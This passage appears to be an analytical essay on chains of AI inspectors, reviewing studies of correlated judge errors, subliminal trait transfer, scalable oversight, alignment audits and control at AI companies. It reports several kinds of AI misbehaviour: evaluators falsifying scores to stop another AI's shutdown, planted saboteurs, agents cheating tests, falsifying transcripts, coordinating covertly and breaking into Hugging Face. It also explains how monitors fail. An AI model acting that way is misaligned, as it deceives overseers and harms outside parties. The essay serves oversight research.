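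| Number of inspectors | Missed by all, if independent | Missed by all, if a tenth of misses are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.007% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | just over 1% |

Adding inspectors will never bring the last column below 1 percent, and it will cause more false alarms. If each of the ten inspectors examines all thousand delegates and independently accuses one loyal delegate in a hundred, together they will accuse about 96 loyal delegates.

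In this example, adding one unrelated inspector reduces missed betrayals more than adding any number of copies. Two of the inspectors with the shared defect miss about 18 betrayals in 1,000. If the ruler adds a third that misses half of all betrayals but fails independently of the other two, the three together miss about 9, which is fewer than a million copies would miss.

The figure of a tenth is only illustrative and is probably far too low for copies of one AI model. If nine tenths of the misses were shared, three copies would still miss 9 percent, compared with 10 percent for one inspector. Even inspectors developed separately may not fail independently. Wheeler cites an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which different programmers wrote programs to the same specification. When one program failed on an input, the others were more likely than chance to fail on it too, perhaps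 because some parts of the specification were hard for everyone. Separately trained AI models may also share errors, and researchers have begun to measure this.

When the inspectors at every level are copies of the same AI, a betrayal that exploits their shared defect gets past all of them. The upper levels still catch negligence and random mistakes, but the first extra level catches most of those, so further levels add almost nothing.

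Rotating the copies has the same limit. If a different copy inspects each delegate every month, a betrayal that one copy missed through an error of its own will probably be caught within a month or two. But every copy has the shared defect, so each new one will miss the same 10 betrayals in 1,000 as the last.

Shared defects weaken mutual inspection most, because copies that check one another may take their agreement as evidence that nothing is wrong. If the defect is a hidden loyalty, all the inspectors in a group of ten may be traitors, though the group can tolerate only three.

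All these percentages hold only if betrayals arise more or less at random. A disloyal delegate that knows the inspectors' shared defect will choose a betrayal that exploits it, and may then succeed every time. If the delegate is a copy of the inspectors, it may find the defect by studying itself. A delegate could also exploit separate flaws in unrelated inspectors, as Kumar's proof did with Lean's kernel and nanoda. The ruler could make this harder by keeping one unrelated inspector secret, as Wheeler suggests for the compiler T, so that no delegate can study it.

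## Experiments in which AI systems inspect AI systems

The calculation about copies assumed, for illustration, that inspectors share a tenth of their misses. Nobody has a good estimate of that share for AI systems that look for disloyalty, but researchers have measured how often language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, get the same exam questions wrong.

### Inspectors that make the same mistakes

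Two good models will agree a lot even if their errors are unrelated. Suppose each answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly. If their errors are independent, both will be right on about 810 questions and both wrong on about 10, so they will match on 820. A useful measure of similarity counts only the agreement beyond this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two models match on 910 questions, κ is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. Both are then wrong on 55 questions, instead of the 10 expected if they were independent. The second model would catch only 45 of the first one's 100 mistakes, half as many as an independent model would.

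Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refined this measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to reflect each model's confidence. They then had nine models judge the written answers of 39 models to hard questions in 14 subjects. The judges had no answer key. The 39 models also took the questions as a multiple-choice test, which measured their real accuracy.

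All nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between resemblance and marks. Some of this reflects real quality, because a model that resembles a good judge is probably good too. But after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained. One judge from Alibaba's Qwen family passed 71 percent of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model and 67 percent of those from Meta's Llama model, even though the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice test, 51 percent to 41.

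This is probably because a judge without an answer key accepts wrong answers that it would have given too. Choosing a judge from another company helps only if that judge makes different mistakes, and such judges may be getting harder to find. Goel and colleagues compared each of 130 models with models of similar accuracy from other developers, and found that the more capable models shared more of their mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend.

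These results are correlations. Testing for cause would require making a model less similar to others without also making it worse, and Goel and colleagues point out that nobody knows how to do that. All the models date from early 2025 or before. More importantly for the ruler, the questions tested knowledge, and two models that give the same wrong answer to a chemistry question might still differ in whom they would serve. The study is therefore good evidence against relying on AI inspectors to correct one another's honest errors, but weaker evidence about whether they would turn disloyal together.

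### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

Inspectors with a common ancestor might also pick up traits from the systems they inspect. Cloud and colleagues reported an example in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), which Nief, Fu and colleagues described and partly repeated in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). The experimenters tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers, then fine-tune (train a little further) a "student" model on the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it names cats more often than before, although it has never seen the instruction about cats.

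*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) reports that a student model can pick up bad behaviour in the same way, from training data that contain none. A delegate whose goals had changed could then pass the change to any inspector that the regime trained on its reports, and someone who read every report would find nothing wrong. Finnveden and colleagues worried that testers would drift because of what they learned from delegates, but here an inspector could drift even if a reader could see nothing in the reports that would cause it. The trait passes only through training, however, so an inspector that just reads the reports is not exposed to it in this way.

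Cloud and colleagues thought the cause was that teacher and student had started training from the same initial parameters. When two models share a starting point, training the student to imitate the teacher on any subject tends to move its parameters towards the teacher's. They found no transfer between models that started from different parameters. If a shared starting point were the only cause, the ruler could protect her inspectors by building them from a separate one.

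Later studies disagree about this. Nief and colleagues attribute the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves compute by training a small add-on instead of the model's original parameters. They found that training with a medium-sized add-on raised the share of answers in which a Qwen model named wolves from 9 percent to 50 percent, while a very large add-on raised it only to 10 percent. The effect vanished when they trained all the parameters, and largely vanished when the model's standing instructions differed between training and testing.

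*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (August 2026) argues that teacher and student must share starting parameters for transfer to occur. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (October 2026) reports transfer between models with different starting parameters, training data, sizes and architectures, and finds that the add-ons are unnecessary too. The October result should carry more weight if others can repeat it, because one clear case of transfer would refute a claim that it can't happen. It concerns models not yet trained as chat assistants, though, so Nief and colleagues may still be right about the assistants they tested.

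A liking for wolves is very different from loyalty to a rival. Still, a ruler could avoid most of the risk by never training inspectors on anything the delegates wrote, though that might be expensive in a regime where AI systems write nearly everything.

### Weaker systems that oversee stronger ones

Layered inspection is also difficult when the delegates are more capable than the system the ruler trusts. She could use the trusted system to check a slightly more capable one, use that one to check the next, and so on up to the most capable delegate. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how often such a chain of checks would work.

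They first had models play four games, each between a guard and an opponent trying to defeat it:

- In Mafia, a party game, five villagers try to identify a secret killer among them before the killer eliminates too many of them.
- In Debate, a judge listens to two models that argue for opposite answers to a question. The judge is the guard.
- In Backdoor Code, one model hides a harmful function in a program and another has to say whether the program is suspicious.
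- In Wargames, one model plays an AI that is trying to escape from a fictional company, another plays its monitor, and a third narrates what happens.

Engels and colleagues gave each model separate ratings as a guard and as an opponent in each game. They used the Elo system from chess, in which a player rated 400 points above another should win ten games out of eleven. They fitted lines relating these ratings to the models' general ability. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, greater ability helped guards more than opponents. In Backdoor Code it helped opponents more, because more capable opponents produced more backdoors that worked, not because they hid them better.

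The fitted lines can be used to calculate the best number of steps. Adding steps narrows the gap at each one, but every step has to succeed. Suppose the strongest delegate is 800 points above the trusted system in general ability, and guarding is enough easier than attacking to give a guard a 400-point advantage over an opponent of equal ability. If the trusted system inspects the delegate directly, it succeeds 9 percent of the time. With two steps, the chance at each is 50 percent, which gives 25 percent overall. Four steps give 33 percent, and eight give 27 percent. Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is best if guarding is no easier than attacking. In this example, that single step would succeed about 1 percent of the time.

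For the real games, they estimated the chance of success when the strongest system is 400 points above the trusted one.

| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds | Best number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% | Rises as the gap grows |
| Mafia | 13.5% | Rises as the gap grows |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% | Two in a middle range, otherwise one |
| Wargames | 9.4% | Rises as the gap grows |

The figure for Debate is less impressive than it looks, because a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. All four chances fall further as the gap widens.

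I would not read much into the exact percentages, and neither should a ruler.

Engels and colleagues had the models play only single steps, then calculated the results for multiple steps by assuming that the steps are independent. The opponents were ordinary models instructed to deceive, and a simulated escape differs from a real one. The general pattern is therefore more useful than the specific numbers. Extra layers of oversight help when checking is easier than cheating, and otherwise only add places where oversight can fail.

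A regime would also have to repeat this chain of inspections whenever it upgraded its systems. Engels and colleagues give a formula for how the risk builds up. If each upgrade has a 1 percent chance of going wrong and the regime upgrades once a year, it has an even chance of losing control within 69 years. To keep those odds over a thousand years, it would have to cut the risk to about 0.07 percent per upgrade, or stop upgrading, as Finnveden and colleagues suggest in the extreme case. The calculation also assumes that the first guard is loyal.

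### Looking for goals that researchers planted

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to pursue high scores instead of doing its tasks properly, and to conceal this. They then asked four teams of people who did not know the hidden objective to find it. Three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

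Unlike people, who can play such a game only once, an AI auditor can start afresh each time. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, describes an AI investigator that played the same game and could talk to the model, search its training data and examine its internals. It found the hidden goal in 13 percent of runs, and often failed because it fixed on an early guess. When the researchers ran many investigators in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42 percent.

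That gain is smaller than it sounds. If each run has a 13 percent chance of finding the goal, four independent investigators have a 43 percent chance that at least one of them finds it. Either the copies were making the same mistakes, or some of them found the goal and it was lost when their findings were pooled. Anthropic also used this game while developing the investigator, so the results may overstate its ability. A second AI auditor held hundreds of conversations with each model and uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to read many suspicious transcripts to identify them.

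*AuditBench* is a much larger test. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in copies of a Llama model, among them flattery, made-up citations and a secret preference for Russia's interests. They planted each behaviour in two ways, through examples of it and through documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gave 56 models. The auditor, a small Anthropic model called Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. Each time, it could make ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

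| What the auditor could use besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Results from an automated behaviour test | 30.9% |
| A device that pushes the model's internals towards honesty | 22.3% |
| A helper model that writes the start of many replies for the target to finish | 51.6% |
| A helper model that writes many pieces of plain text for the target to continue | 58.0% |

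The best tools worked entirely from outside the model. This is a problem for Finnveden and colleagues' scheme, which relies on reading delegates' internals, although the tools for doing so are new and did help with some behaviours. One group of models was sceptical about AI regulation only when specific laws came up. Chat alone exposed this in one of 16 runs, a tool that picks out concepts active inside the model raised that to eight, and two of the outside tools reached 15.

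Pushing models towards honesty hurt the audits because the models admitted to faults they didn't have, which sent the auditor after false leads. The auditor also made poor use of good tools. In two thirds of the runs where it had to write its own texts for the target to continue, it never tried to.

How the researchers had planted a behaviour affected the auditor's success as much as the tools did. Averaged over all the tools, the auditor succeeded 51.3 percent of the time with the easiest group of models and 22.2 percent with the hardest, which had learned from examples and had the stronger training against confessing. With the hardest group, the auditor did worse with most tools than with chat alone. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so these rates don't show how often the auditor would wrongly report one in a model that had none.

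### Evidence that got lost on the way up

A smaller Anthropic experiment did include benign models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage the company's work and left two others benign. An automated auditor held about 2,100 staged conversations with each model, scored and summarised them, and wrote an overall report. A researcher who normally audits the company's new models then had two hours to determine which models were saboteurs.

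He judged all five correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97 percent for each of the three saboteurs and below 50 percent for each of the other two. But the automated auditor's own report exposed only one of the three saboteurs.

The inspector's notes on individual conversations almost always flagged the sabotage, and some of the conversations contained plain statements of intent. But its overall report left this evidence out, and the evidence was lost in the average scores, which covered thousands of conversations in which all five models behaved oddly. The researcher found it by reading the conversations with the worst scores. So an inspector that isn't trying to deceive can still send a ruler a reassuring summary, and a ruler who read only the summary in this case would have kept two saboteurs. She could guard against this with fairly little effort by sometimes reading the raw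 records herself, starting with those that scored worst.

These saboteurs were easy to catch because nobody had trained them to hide. Treutlein and colleagues expect much more trouble with a model whose sabotage looks like honest mistakes, or one that recognises an audit and behaves well until the audit ends. One saboteur's written reasoning included the question of whether the situation was "real or a test", and the model then refused an improper order.

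Finnveden and colleagues hoped that testers could find and remove whatever gives a simulation away. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) measured how often staged coding tasks pass for real ones. Giving the auditor real instructions, tools and code to build its tests from raised the rate from 4.6 percent to 32.8 percent. An undetectable test would presumably reach about 50 percent. The models cheated about as often in the more realistic tests, which is mildly reassuring because it suggests that their good behavior in the earlier tests was not merely a result of those tests being obvious.

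### Evaluators that protect other models

In all the experiments above, the auditor was trying to do its job. In 2026 Potter and colleagues at the University of California tested whether an AI evaluator would report honestly when its report could get another AI shut down. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* covers eight leading models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers told each model about its past dealings with another AI system but never asked it to protect that system.

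The test closest to the ruler's problem appears in *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models in defiance of user instructions*, apparently a version of the same study. A company asks the model to score another AI agent's work. According to a policy document, the company will shut down any agent that scores below a threshold, for example 80. The other agent's true score is below the threshold, so an honest evaluation would lead to its shutdown.

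Potter and colleagues report that all eight models acted to protect the other system in some of their scenarios, in up to 99 percent of trials. Fortune (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro, in its written reasoning, invented technical reasons for marking wrong answers as right so that the other agent would stay above the threshold. Claude Haiku 4.5 instead openly refused the task. An open refusal is much less dangerous to a ruler than a false score, because she learns that she needs another inspector.

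The result has held up fairly well so far. *Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication on LessWrong with 50 trials per condition, found the same trend in most scenarios. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, but Gemini 3 Flash's differed by more than 20. A separate experiment, Rundong Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, had four models make decisions about shutdown. When models were judging themselves, mentioning another AI system made some of them far more self-protective. The rate of self-protection rose from 1 percent to 43 percent for GPT-4o and from 2 percent to 83 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. Other models followed instructions throughout.

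Nobody knows why this happens. The researchers suggested to Fortune (2026) that it might be a general aversion to harming others, perhaps copied from human writing, or "something resembling AI solidarity". If the model dislikes causing harm, it might report honestly when the penalty is retraining rather than shutdown. Milder penalties also make honest reports cost less in Tirole's model. Solidarity would be harder to deal with, because the model might protect other AIs from the ruler whatever the penalty was.

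The ruler could also avoid telling an inspector what will happen to a delegate that fails. Rotating inspectors might help, because the models were more protective of a partner that had cooperated with them, and an inspector that has never met the delegate has no such history. But rotation would be only a partial remedy, because models also protected partners they recognised as uncooperative. Mutual inspection seems to be the worst arrangement here, since it requires inspectors to know about one another and to judge the systems that will later judge them.

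### Disloyalty that nobody planted

A ruler might plant disloyal delegates to estimate how many others her inspectors are missing, but the test does not show whether the two kinds are equally hard to find. Suppose she plants 20 among her thousand delegates, and her inspectors find 12 of them, along with 3 disloyal delegates she did not plant. If both kinds are equally hard to find, the inspectors catch 60 percent of each, so there were 5 she did not plant and 2 remain undetected. If the inspectors catch only a tenth of those she did not plant, there were 30, and 27 remain undetected.

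Natural disloyalty could be harder or easier to find than planted disloyalty. It could be harder because, as Sheshadri and colleagues note, fine-tuning changes a small part of a model in ways that are fairly easy to read, whereas a bad goal that grew over all of training might be spread more thinly. It could be easier because the researchers deliberately trained their models not to confess, and a model that drifted by accident may have had no such training. In *AuditBench*, planting the same behaviours differently more than halved the auditor's success, which gives some idea of how much the origin of disloyalty could matter.

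An inspector's failure in a planted test is therefore more informative than its success. An inspector that misses a crude planted loyalty would probably miss a subtle natural one, so the ruler should replace it.

The experiments on solidarity are different, because the researchers tempted the models to protect one another but didn't train them to do it. Treutlein and colleagues came across something similar by accident when one of their benign models, put in the role of a monitor during a test, gave a clearly false report. These observations show that unplanned disloyalty, or at least something that looks like it, can occur in an inspector. A ruler can't learn from them how common it is, because she sees only the cases that some test happened to provoke.

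## Who checks the AI monitors at AI companies today

A large AI company is the closest thing today to the ruler's regime. In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) were working at any one time on Anthropic's busiest internal platform, and other AI systems monitored them, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. OpenAI also uses AI to monitor its agents, but this monitoring did not yet cover all its internal tests when some of the agents broke into another company in July.

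### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to test how well its models could exploit software flaws. It turned off some safeguards to see the models' full capabilities, and it intended each agent to work alone. About 1,200 of the agents found a way to leave one another messages, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by the AI evaluation non-profit METR and the research group Redwood. Between 8 and 13 July, they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

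The agents were trying to pass the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed. Within hours the agents had found a way to cheat that would have earned them full marks. But they wrongly believed that an AI scorer would read their transcripts (records of what each agent thought and did) and fail them for cheating. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

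Much of the trouble therefore came from agents' fear of an inspector that didn't exist, which also led them to study how to falsify their own transcripts. About 7 percent of the transcripts METR examined contained falsified entries, though all were small and obvious trials. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, adds that the agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive humans.

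The agents in the attack worked together readily, which is worrying for a ruler whose delegates are copies. About 95 percent of them ran on a single unreleased research model, and most of the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. They often understood messages that looked too short to make sense, and METR suggests this was because they were the same or similar AIs working on similar tasks. Some deliberately risked failing their own task to gain information for the others. An inspector that behaved like this would be hard to control with individual rewards.

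According to OpenAI, some agents read the messages, decided that the attack was wrong and left, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. Others were easily persuaded. One hesitated because it thought its next step was unauthorised, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. So copies of one model don't all act the same way, at least when they have different tasks and have read different messages. That is mildly encouraging, but OpenAI learned of the attack from a security alert, not from the agents that refused to take part.

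OpenAI thinks the cooperation grew out of training. It had taught its models to work in teams through an official tool, and some learned to improvise other channels when they didn't have it, which training sometimes rewarded. This explanation is plausible, and it makes the incident weak evidence that copies naturally side with each other. But a regime would probably train its delegates to work in teams too.

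### Warnings that people had seen

The AI systems that read models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour were not running on these tests, but ordinary security monitoring was. According to OpenAI's technical report, it produced an alert on 27 June, before the attack, that led staff to agents in an earlier run of the same test. Those agents were already passing messages and probing the internal network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

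On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded a shared service, responders found that someone had taken control of it. Their repair also happened to wipe the message board, and testing resumed two days later. Another team had seen an agent using the message board in late May, but the leaders who handled the July response did not know how important the board was. In June and July, the monitoring worked, but the people above it misjudged what it had found, a problem that another layer of AI inspectors would not have fixed.

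In June the run continued because nobody saw a strong enough reason to stop it. OpenAI has since made pausing the default for the most serious alerts. Its AI monitors now page security staff and researchers, and the staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if the people paged don't respond, and eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe cases.

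This rule is sensible for a company whose staff may be slow or reluctant to interrupt expensive work. But the 30 minutes begin only when a monitor raises an alert, so the rule doesn't help if the monitor misses a problem or notices one and doesn't report it. The monitor is the last check in those cases, and the staff on call are the last check when it does raise an alert.

OpenAI says its current monitors would have caught the agents and paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. That may well be true, but OpenAI had improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident. These agents were also easy to monitor, because they wrote openly in their reasoning about what they were trying to hide.

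In September 2026 OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship, had become harder to monitor. Yet the company relies on such monitoring more heavily for Astra than for earlier models. It requires reasoning to be monitored whenever a model of Astra's class uses tools, but only during training and tests for models like GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI can still watch what Astra does, but it may have less time to intervene if a bad intention shows only once Astra acts.

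### Fifty cases a week

Anthropic's chain has more AI layers. One monitor checks every action by the company's agents before it takes effect. In August it analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked over 21,000, or about one in 47,000. A second system reviews the agents' past actions and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of the most serious cases then go to people.

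The second system flags one or two transcripts in every thousand, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. This implies that it handles roughly 50 to 100 million transcripts a week and that people see about one in every one or two million.

Fifty cases are few enough for people to read carefully. An Anthropic researcher read the worst transcripts himself and found evidence of sabotage that an AI auditor's summary had omitted. But the number of bad cases reviewers see is a poor guide to how many the filters miss. Reviewers would see 50 bad cases in a week when 60 agents misbehaved badly and the filters missed 10, and also in a week when 5,000 agents misbehaved and the filters missed 4,950.

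Reading unflagged transcripts at random would not help much either. If one in 100,000 conceals something serious, a team that reads 1,000 has only a 1 percent chance of finding any. It would be more practical for the company to plant 100 staged cases of misconduct among the transcripts and count how many reach a person. Natural cases might be harder to spot than staged ones, though, as with planted disloyalty in the laboratory.

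### Claude grades Claude's share of the work

Anthropic also uses Claude to measure how much of the company's research Claude does. In September 2026 it published a prototype, the R&D Automation Index, which uses a scale from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (AI working with no human involved). At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls Claude "leading" the work, AI does most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share at level 4 rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August.

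A Claude-based agent sorted 15,000 tasks for the index, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i dati*. Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made the ratings and that using AI to judge AI's work carries a risk.

The boundary between levels 3 and 4 is a matter of judgement, and it greatly affects the result. More than 90 percent of the work was at level 3 or above, so at least 64 percent was at level 3. If Claude rated a tenth of that work a level too low, it would actually lead about 32 percent of the work instead of 26 percent.

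It is hard to guess which way Claude would err. It might exaggerate its contribution if it favours work like its own, or understate it if it wanted to avoid restrictions, since Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers the index as information for a public debate about slowing AI down. Nobody has shown that Claude did either. People could check with fairly little work by regrading a few hundred of the 15,000 tasks without seeing Claude's ratings, much as the engineering colleges in Gujarat repeated a fifth of the auditors' readings.

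### The outsiders' own AI inspectors

The August investigation of OpenAI shows how far an outside check can currently go. OpenAI asked for it, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Two people from METR and one from Redwood spent six days at the company. OpenAI set the dates they could cover and could remove any non-public information from their report. The agreement did not cover whether the safeguards worked, how well OpenAI had investigated, or whether its planned remedies were adequate. OpenAI examined those questions itself and brought in other outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings and help find improvements.

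METR took no fee, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest in Gujarat, where factories paid their auditors. It did use about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. OpenAI also still controlled access, and METR needs companies to keep inviting it in. METR says it knew a harsh report might discourage them and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions. OpenAI also deserves some credit for inviting the investigators back twice, the second time to give them a fuller set of transcripts after they had pointed out gaps.

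The investigators had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and could not read them all. They gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents produced well over a thousand pages, and the investigators could check only some of them. They found errors, including a large amount of data that one agent had overlooked, but no clear case of lying. But METR writes that it "cannot rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol lied" or deliberately misled it.

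In one example of the regress of inspectors, the second inspector was more lenient than the first. An agent in the attack had written a harmless-looking description for a malicious software change. The GPT-5.6 Sol agent that summarised the episode did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR had a second analysis agent review the case, and it replied that the first might have made the behaviour sound *too* worrying, partly because other agents had approved it.

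A model from another developer would have had no part in the attack, but OpenAI might not have wanted a competitor's system to read its transcripts. A second human team could instead reread 100 randomly chosen transcripts, though that would take time. The main facts, such as how many agents joined in, don't depend much on one model's interpretation, and OpenAI's account agrees with METR's on most of what happened.

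Others wanted much more access. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* called OpenAI's terms extremely restrictive. The commenter asked for the sort of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates air crashes, and wanted the law to require it if companies won't agree. METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, including whether the developer's remedies would work. These could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

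### Who chooses the auditor

Anthropic has pledged to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams. The evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor figures such as the automation index. OpenAI has made a similar pledge. Using several organisations is an improvement because one can notice what another has missed or played down. But each company would invite its own inspectors and could presumably stop inviting them.

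The public doesn't necessarily see more when outside assessors get more access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its broad conclusions and to say where they depended on redacted material. Anthropic's reason is fair, particularly to anyone who wants AI development to slow down. But readers can't check how METR got from the evidence to its conclusions, so they have to rely on its reputation, even though METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

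METR has earned some of that reputation by criticising companies that cooperate with it. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found fault with Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, partly because the company's argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

Governments have also begun to take an interest in auditors. In September 2026, six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that provides for an outside auditor. California's AB 1405 concerns a register of AI auditors, and Illinois's SB 315 concerns audits starting in 2028.

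A register makes it easier to identify auditors and complain about bad ones, but it does not by itself stop a company from picking the most lenient auditor on it. The threat of being struck off did not keep Gujarat's auditors honest. If AI companies hire their own auditors, as companies usually do, an audit law will probably also need to require that auditors are assigned independently, paid from a central fund and have their work rechecked, as in the Gujarat reform.

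### A company has neighbours

Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's monitoring detected the agents' activity. Hugging Face was outside OpenAI's chain of inspectors, had its own reasons to look for intruders, and did not need OpenAI's permission to publish what it found. When a company is subject to the law, many others can also help check it without its permission. Courts can make it hand over records, legislators can change the terms of auditors' access, and employees can leave and talk to the press.

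A regime with no higher authority has none of these checks unless the ruler allows them. She decides whether to investigate, chooses the investigators and the dates they may examine, and can redact the whole report. If her delegates broke into a provincial bank, the bank's security might well be another copy of the same AI.

The ruler could keep some banks, ports and newspapers outside her AI system, run by people or unrelated AI, so that someone would notice when her delegates misbehaved. These institutions would be useful to her only if they could publish what they found without her permission, and few rulers have tolerated that for long.
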